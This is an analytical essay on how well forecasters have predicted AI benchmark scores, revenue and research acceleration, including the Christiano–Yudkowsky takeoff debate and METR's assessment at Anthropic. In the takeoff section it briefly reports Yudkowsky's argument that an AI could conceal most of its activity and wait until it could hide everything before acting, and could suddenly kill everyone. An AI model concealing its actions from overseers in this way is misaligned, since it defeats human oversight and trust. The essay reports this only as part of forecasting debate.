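Two of the other results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks, and testers had not run some of the strongest models. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July, halfway through the forecast period, so the final score comes from a different test from the one people made forecasts about.

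Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five tests, about 81% of these ranges contained it, varying from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The ranges were much better calibrated than those in the first round of Steinhardt's contest.

### A backtest and the forecasts for 2026

A *backtest* applies a forecasting method to old data and checks the forecast against what happened later. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability index from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that later set a record on the index was a reasoning model. A straight line still came close, which is encouraging. But the researchers designed the index after that year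 was over, so the test was easier than a real forecast would have been.

Several forecasts for 2026 already look too low. In a LEAP panel survey in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

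Luck may explain part of this apparent four years of progress in a few weeks. A reader of the article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous four leaders had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The question also counts the highest score on any edition of the test, which rewards lucky runs. A model that can solve 20% of such problems has a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If four equally good models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 51%. The experts probably underestimated AI programming, but a forecaster has to allow for luck when predicting a record on a small test.

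The panel's next miss is harder to explain this way. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members predicted the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a current figure of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

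The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend since 2019. At the faster rate METR had found for models since 2023, the horizon would have reached almost 6 hours by December. The experts may have had good reasons to discount the recent speed-up, but the choice between these two trends mattered more than any detail of the test.

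Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey despite overestimating most of the test scores. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this was much too low and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours, far more than METR's original tasks could measure reliably.

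Cotra forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost exactly what extending the trend would give. The best score at the time was 154, and the index was rising by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, so the rise has been 20 points instead of the forecast 15. Epoch AI revised its method in 2026, which may account for part of the difference. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* at one point thought 170–175 the most likely range, giving it a 29% chance. The market's question comes from AI Digest's 2026 survey and settles on 31 December.

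Other forecasters were similarly surprised. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and a rival OpenAI model beat its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then beat them again.

### Why some forecasts were closer than others

The AI Digest forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022, but the panel's results in 2026 make it doubtful that people have learned to forecast benchmarks.

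| Forecasts made | Forecasters | Time ahead | Errors on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind | 10 months | Far too low on two of four tests |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament participants | About 2 years | Too low on MATH and MMLU |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest readers | 1 year | Close on two tests, too low on two, too high on one |
| November–December 2025 | LEAP experts | 1 year | Too low within weeks |
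| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | 8 months | 91% of the forecast horizon reached before the survey closed |

A shorter range doesn't explain the pattern well. The Hypermind forecasters missed MATH by 38 points when forecasting ten months ahead. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a contest that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned in 2019. Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. Range probably still matters over longer periods, since errors in a growth rate compound, but within a year or two a single new model can matter more.

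Better data probably helped. In 2021 forecasters had almost no trend in MATH scores to extend. By the end of 2024 they had a longer record of how scores climb once models start to solve a test, and several AI Digest respondents used it. But extrapolating from it led some of them to forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, and was little help on FrontierMath before o3.

The choice of forecasters may matter as much. AI Digest's readers correctly expected rapid progress, while the tournament's superforecasters had expected slow growth in both spending and efficiency. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same readers' forecasts would have been much less accurate. LEAP's experts had another year of data when they forecast LiveCodeBench Pro, but their median forecast was still too low.

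The forecasters' record also depends on which tests were chosen. AI Digest chose prominent benchmarks linked to AI research. Developers were already trying to improve their scores on some of these, and Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first when it announced a model. Forecasters could reasonably expect such scores to rise and developers to publish them. Their success is weaker evidence of how well people can forecast results on obscure tests, or progress in abilities that no company is trying to demonstrate.

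### From test scores to effects in the world

The AI Digest survey also asked respondents to forecast the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence ranges contained the result, compared with about 81% for the tests.

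Part of this error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better estimate for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the better starting point and removed about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

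People made the opposite mistake about public attention. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Both forecasts concern AI's effect on society, but expecting AI to matter more would have improved the first and worsened the second.

The survey's questions on danger used the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. The forecasters gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the level for model autonomy would also rise from low to medium, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The median forecast on the fourth question, about persuasion, was 40%, but the question never resolved because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. The forecasters were partly predicting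 how a company would judge and label its own models, so their forecasts are weaker evidence about actual harm.

Cotra also overestimated test scores and underestimated revenue. But Prieto found that forecasters in the earlier Metaculus contest underestimated test scores and overestimated computing power, the number of research papers, and possibly economic measures. The gap between scores and effects therefore has no consistent direction that forecasters could correct for. Prieto adds that some of those measures, such as the power of the world's top supercomputers, have little to do with AI progress.

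Practical tasks fall between benchmark scores and real-world effects. In January 2026 Cotra made ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and graded them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had finished a Pokémon game in May, and AI mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts. But there was no clear example of an AI organising a child's birthday party for 20 guests, which Cotra had considered about 80% likely by December, and a wedding for 100 still looked far off. Cotra judged that, overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, but progress differed greatly between problems with a checkable answer and projects that involve suppliers, guests and a budget. Cotra also notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

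Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether high scores mean general intelligence is close. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. Respondents who expected it after 2030 did just as well on the benchmarks, so the group's accuracy doesn't by itself support the 2030 date. The tournament also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk.

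An alternative is to forecast AI's effects directly, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking economists, AI company employees and three other groups how AI would affect the US economy. But effects are often hard to measure even in the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts when AI will automate coding from how much it speeds up programmers now, and assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Estimates of the current speed-up range from 1.04-fold in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low, to 4-fold in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Subtracting 1 gives starting values of 0.04 and 3, a 75-fold difference, so two forecasters who agreed on the growth rate could still start more than six doublings apart.

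## What benchmark gains show about rapid progress

Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI since the early 2000s, have argued for years over whether AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. Both think it could transform the world quickly, but they disagree about what will happen shortly before then. Their argument led to a rare bet on a public test.

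### Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's

Christiano set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so this "gradual" progress would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

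In a September 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone. He agreed that every system has forerunners, but argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the impact. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, added little to existing methods but broke the trend in Go performance. An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly without an abrupt change in its abilities, because an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

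Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from evolution. Chimpanzees share most of our brain machinery but have nothing like our effect on the world. Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, and that a trait can change very quickly when nothing is optimising it. He expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly because developers will be optimising for it. Yudkowsky replied that a few genetic changes had produced a mind able to handle a huge range of new problems, so a small change to an AI's design might do the same.

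Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views suggest different patterns in benchmark scores, though neither predicts exact scores. If Christiano is right, scores should mostly stay on trend for tasks that companies are spending heavily to improve, and leaps should be more common on neglected tasks. A large, simultaneous leap on many of the well-funded tasks would therefore be strong evidence against his view. Yudkowsky's view suggests more broken trends, but another year on trend is only weak evidence against it, because it also allows scores to rise steadily until shortly before a disaster.

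### The olympiad bet

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and which would resolve soon. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025, and staked reputation instead of money. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

Christiano had raised his estimate after looking at past exams. Solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, some problems suit a computer, and the bet allowed four attempts. He thought the hardest problem in each exam was a better test of ability, and gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving it.

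The value of the result as evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable each person said the result was:

$$\frac{P(\text{gold}\mid\text{Yudkowsky})}{P(\text{gold}\mid\text{Christiano})} = \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. An observer who had trusted the two equally would move from even odds to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, or from 50% to 67%. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, and the observer would have moved only to 48%. Christiano stood to lose much more credibility than Yudkowsky because his forecast was more confident.

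He also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to about 50%. His odds would rise by a factor of 2 in the first case (from 1:3 to 2:3) and 2.3 in the second (from 3:7 to 1:1), both close to the ratio of 2 that the bet implies. He would update less if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and not at all if it won silver or bronze.

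Google's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, so this rule required no update. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest, and Christiano had promised a smaller update in that case.

Yudkowsky gave no separate figure for the hardest problem, but an invented one shows how much the distinction could matter. The table splits Christiano's 8% evenly and assumes that Yudkowsky's 16% consisted of 10% for gold with the hardest problem and 6% for gold without it:

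| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | 50% trust in Yudkowsky becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, including the hardest problem | 4% | 10% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Gold without it | 4% | 6% | 1.5 | 60% |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 0.91 | 48% |

Even a ratio of 2 compares only how well the two men forecast this contest. It is evidence about takeoff only if their forecasts followed from their views on takeoff. That connection is weak, because someone with no opinion on takeoff could have put the chance of gold at 30% after noticing how many olympiad problems suit a computer.

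Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals AI models earned at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about what AI could do. Evan Chen, the US team's coach, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems. He rated the five problems the models solved from 5 to 25, and the sixth 50. Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and its Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad in May 2025. The 2025 IMO had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so the new models had almost no chance to show a moderate improvement. Their failure on the sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

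Epoch AI did credit the models with a gain in reliability. Each had one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a format that no program could check.

Epoch AI and Christiano measured surprise from different dates. In 2021 both bettors thought gold was unlikely, but by mid-2025 people who followed AI mathematics already knew most of what the medals that July would show. Most of the evidence had therefore arrived gradually over the intervening years.

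### Jumps that come from the measure

A benchmark score can jump even when the underlying ability improves steadily. In 2022 researchers described "emergent abilities" on tasks where small language models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produced many of these jumps.

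Consider a problem with 20 steps, all of which have to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, its chance of a correct final answer is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^{20}$$

Suppose that its error rate on each step halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Score with credit for each step | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 12% |
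| 3 | 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 78% |

The all-or-nothing score rises sharply in the middle years while the partial-credit score seems to level off, even though both come from the same steady halving of errors.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the sudden improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent leaps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. They then produced similar apparent leaps in image-recognition systems by choosing a similarly harsh rule.

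There are two good replies. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work, argued that exact match is often the right measure, because a nearly correct sum is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even when they used a smooth measure. The scoring rule therefore explains many leaps, but not all.

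Wei's reply leads back to Yudkowsky's argument. An employer who needs all 20 steps right will find the model useless in year 1 and valuable in year 4, so steady progress can have an abrupt effect. A forecaster should record both the partial-credit score, which gives earlier warning, and the all-or-nothing score, which better tracks when the model becomes useful.

### The faster time horizon

METR's time horizon gives some of the best-known evidence that progress has sped up. On METR's original task suite, the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months for models released since 2024, compared with every 6.4 months over the full period since 2019.

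The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could explain part of this, since models should cross it unusually fast and leading models were crossing it in 2024. If that were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once models reached the harder tasks beyond it.

Progress did not obviously slow in the harder range. METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. A 12-fold rise in a year is a doubling about every 3.3 months, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

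AI agents doing AI research are very unlikely to have caused a speed-up that began in 2024, because agents were too weak then. Such a speed-up fits better with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by *reinforcement learning* (RL), rewarding successful attempts at problems. We can't learn much from the horizon about a second speed-up in 2026, because the best models had reached the limit of METR's first suite by that spring.

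### METR's visit to Anthropic

A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses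 gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Its tentative guess is that AI assistance caused about 80% of it. If so, AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

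Forecasters can examine the 1.9, but the evidence for that 80% is mostly secret. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A steeper slope, a step or a late arrival

Three explanations fit much of the public data. The simplest is that Anthropic's progress became permanently faster. Another is that one model, Mythos, was a single large step. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 10 more. That year's gain is 25 points, about 1.7 times the usual gain, but the next year's is 15 again.

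Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a one-time jump with no change of pace. But the assessment also included unreleased models, and Mowshowitz thinks their scores rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos combined with growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. On that reading, growth still accelerates, but by about 30% less than the headline figure suggests, since the pace rises by 63% instead of 90%.

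The blogger nostalgebraist offers a third explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, also about twofold. If Anthropic was later to apply reinforcement learning on a large scale, then each company has sped up once for the same reason, and the leading edge of the field has not sped up twice, to four times its pace before 2024.

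This is a strong objection to treating the timing as proof that AI is now improving itself, because coding agents can't explain OpenAI's earlier speed-up. But it doesn't contradict METR's estimate of the pace, and METR saw internal data on RL that nostalgebraist did not. The explanations also predict different trends, since a late arrival of RL should leave Anthropic on a new, steady slope, while AI that speeds up research should make the slope keep rising.

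### How much help a doubling would take

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Growth in capability comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To reach four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms must improve three times as fast.

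Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as their own labour. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

and tripling the speed with the same experiment compute takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a factor of 4 to 9 at the start. Because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra thinks the figure may now be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

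The agreement offers limited reassurance, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work and the calculation is very sensitive to the estimate of overall progress it starts from. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms need to contribute 1.8 units instead of three, and the labour factor falls from 9 to 3.2. Using a different index analysis therefore changes the inferred help from AI almost threefold.

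### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called *pretraining*. The model's *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Loss avoids many of the difficulties of measuring progress with a benchmark. It requires no answer key or judge, and it reflects every small improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

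In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same unpublished code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose by roughly 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

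The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI may have struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and, within a few months, applied two years of accumulated research and computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around March in similar terms.

The fall between February and November would have taken about five years at the old rate, so a two-year backlog doesn't obviously explain all of it. But the old rate includes the years when pretraining had stalled, which makes normal progress look slower than it was. A backlog can be used only once, so if gw is right, the fall should slow down soon.

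Loss also misses much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and stressed that loss does not depend on RL. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the index's usual pace, that gap is nearly a year and a half of progress.

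The two measures therefore put the acceleration at different times. Capability scores began improving faster in 2024, when loss did not, and loss began improving faster in 2026, when OpenAI's capability scores showed no matching change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, which a test of next-token prediction can't detect. METR presents this as a hypothesis that it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

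Using loss to set limits could make it a less informative measure of capability. A company that must not go below a certain loss would have a reason to put more effort into RL, as Lorica notes in discussing Anthropic's objections. Capability could then keep rising while the loss stayed the same.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. However, its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

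In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI might contribute a lot but only keep progress at its usual rate. Google DeepMind may also have sped up since October. But a forecaster should give the October report more weight until the company publishes newer figures, because the report describes measurements and the November remark is an executive's judgment.

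OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly distinguished activity from progress. It reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably would not speed up as much. A team that runs three times as many experiments may learn much less than three times as much if it has already tried the best ideas.

### From test scores to useful work

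Even if scores really are accelerating, useful work may not be speeding up as much. A programming benchmark accepts code that passes its automatic checks, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that when METR compared the two standards, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

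The effect on a trend depends on whether that share changes:

$$\text{usable share} = \text{share passing the tests} \times \text{share of those that maintainers accept}$$

If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80% and maintainers always accept half of the passing code, the share of usable code rises from 20% to 40%. The pass rate is twice the usable share, but both double. Once the pass rate nears 100%, the usable share can still double as models learn to write cleaner code, but the saturated test won't show that progress. The pass rate can therefore overstate current ability and hide a later acceleration.

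Judgment may lag further behind. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in programming and mathematics to RL, which works best when a program can check the result. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. That would help explain why METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

Companies' internal data show the same unevenness. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

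*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. Naam estimated time horizons at 80% reliability from models' capability scores and compared them with horizons from real work inside two companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, the comparison implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

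Part of that gap probably comes from differences in how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to each task, who can take at least five times as long as a project's own maintainers. If the companies' figures are based on the time their own staff would need, they would list a much shorter time for the same task.

Some real tasks may also be impossible as written, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of them are, an 80% success rate overall requires

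$$\frac{0.80}{0.85} \approx 94\%$$

on the rest. That raises the required odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. With the slope in the earlier worked example of a time horizon, the 80% horizon becomes about 4.5 times as short. Together with a fivefold difference in human times, this would account for a 23-fold gap without any difference in ability.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. This finding is harder to dismiss, because a constant difference in how people time or choose tasks would change the level of a horizon but not its growth. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, it will be good evidence that test scores are rising faster than the ability to do useful work.

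GDPval scores can mislead forecasters about jobs in a similar way, because the benchmark covers only self-contained tasks. Suppose such tasks take up 40% of someone's week and AI makes them four times as fast. They would then take 10% of the original week, and the whole job would take 70%. A later model that did these tasks instantly would raise the benchmark score further but save only another 10% of the original week. Forecasting job losses requires knowing what fills the other 60%.

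### Observations that would separate the explanations

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI progress has really accelerated can look for evidence that the rival explanations would not produce:

| Possible cause of faster scores | What to check |
|---|---|
| A change of test | Run old and new models on both versions. If the gap between two old models grows on the new version, the test has changed the slope |
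| More spending | Compare models that used similar amounts of training compute and had the same budget for answering |
| Targeting | Use new tasks that developers could not have prepared for, including ones that only people can grade |
| A single step | See whether the next few models continue on the steeper line or return to the old slope |
| A late start on a known method | See whether the company settles at a new steady pace, and whether others sped up when they adopted the method |
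| AI speeding up AI research | See whether the pace keeps rising, and whether it rises after a company starts using a stronger model internally |

The last check depends on timing. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model's arrival and its effect on later research. If scores leap on the day a model appears, that model's help with research can't be the cause, although help from its predecessors might be.

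It also helps to follow each company separately, because combined growth can speed up even when each company grows at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

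Total revenue can grow faster each year even when every company grows at a constant rate. If one company starts with revenue of $4 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third. The record for the best AI model can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

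It could become clear fairly soon whether the faster progress is a one-time step or a lasting change. In dprkay's plot, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, roughly twice the usual 15. The public Epoch index stood at 174 in November 2026. If its units are similar, the old pace would take it to about 189 by November 2027 and the new pace to about 203. After six months the two paths would differ by 7 points, which should be enough to distinguish them if most record-setting models fall within 3 points of the trend. A score well above 203 in November 2027 would suggest that the pace was still rising, provided that Epoch AI hadn't changed its method again and the same models were also doing better on work that needs human grading.
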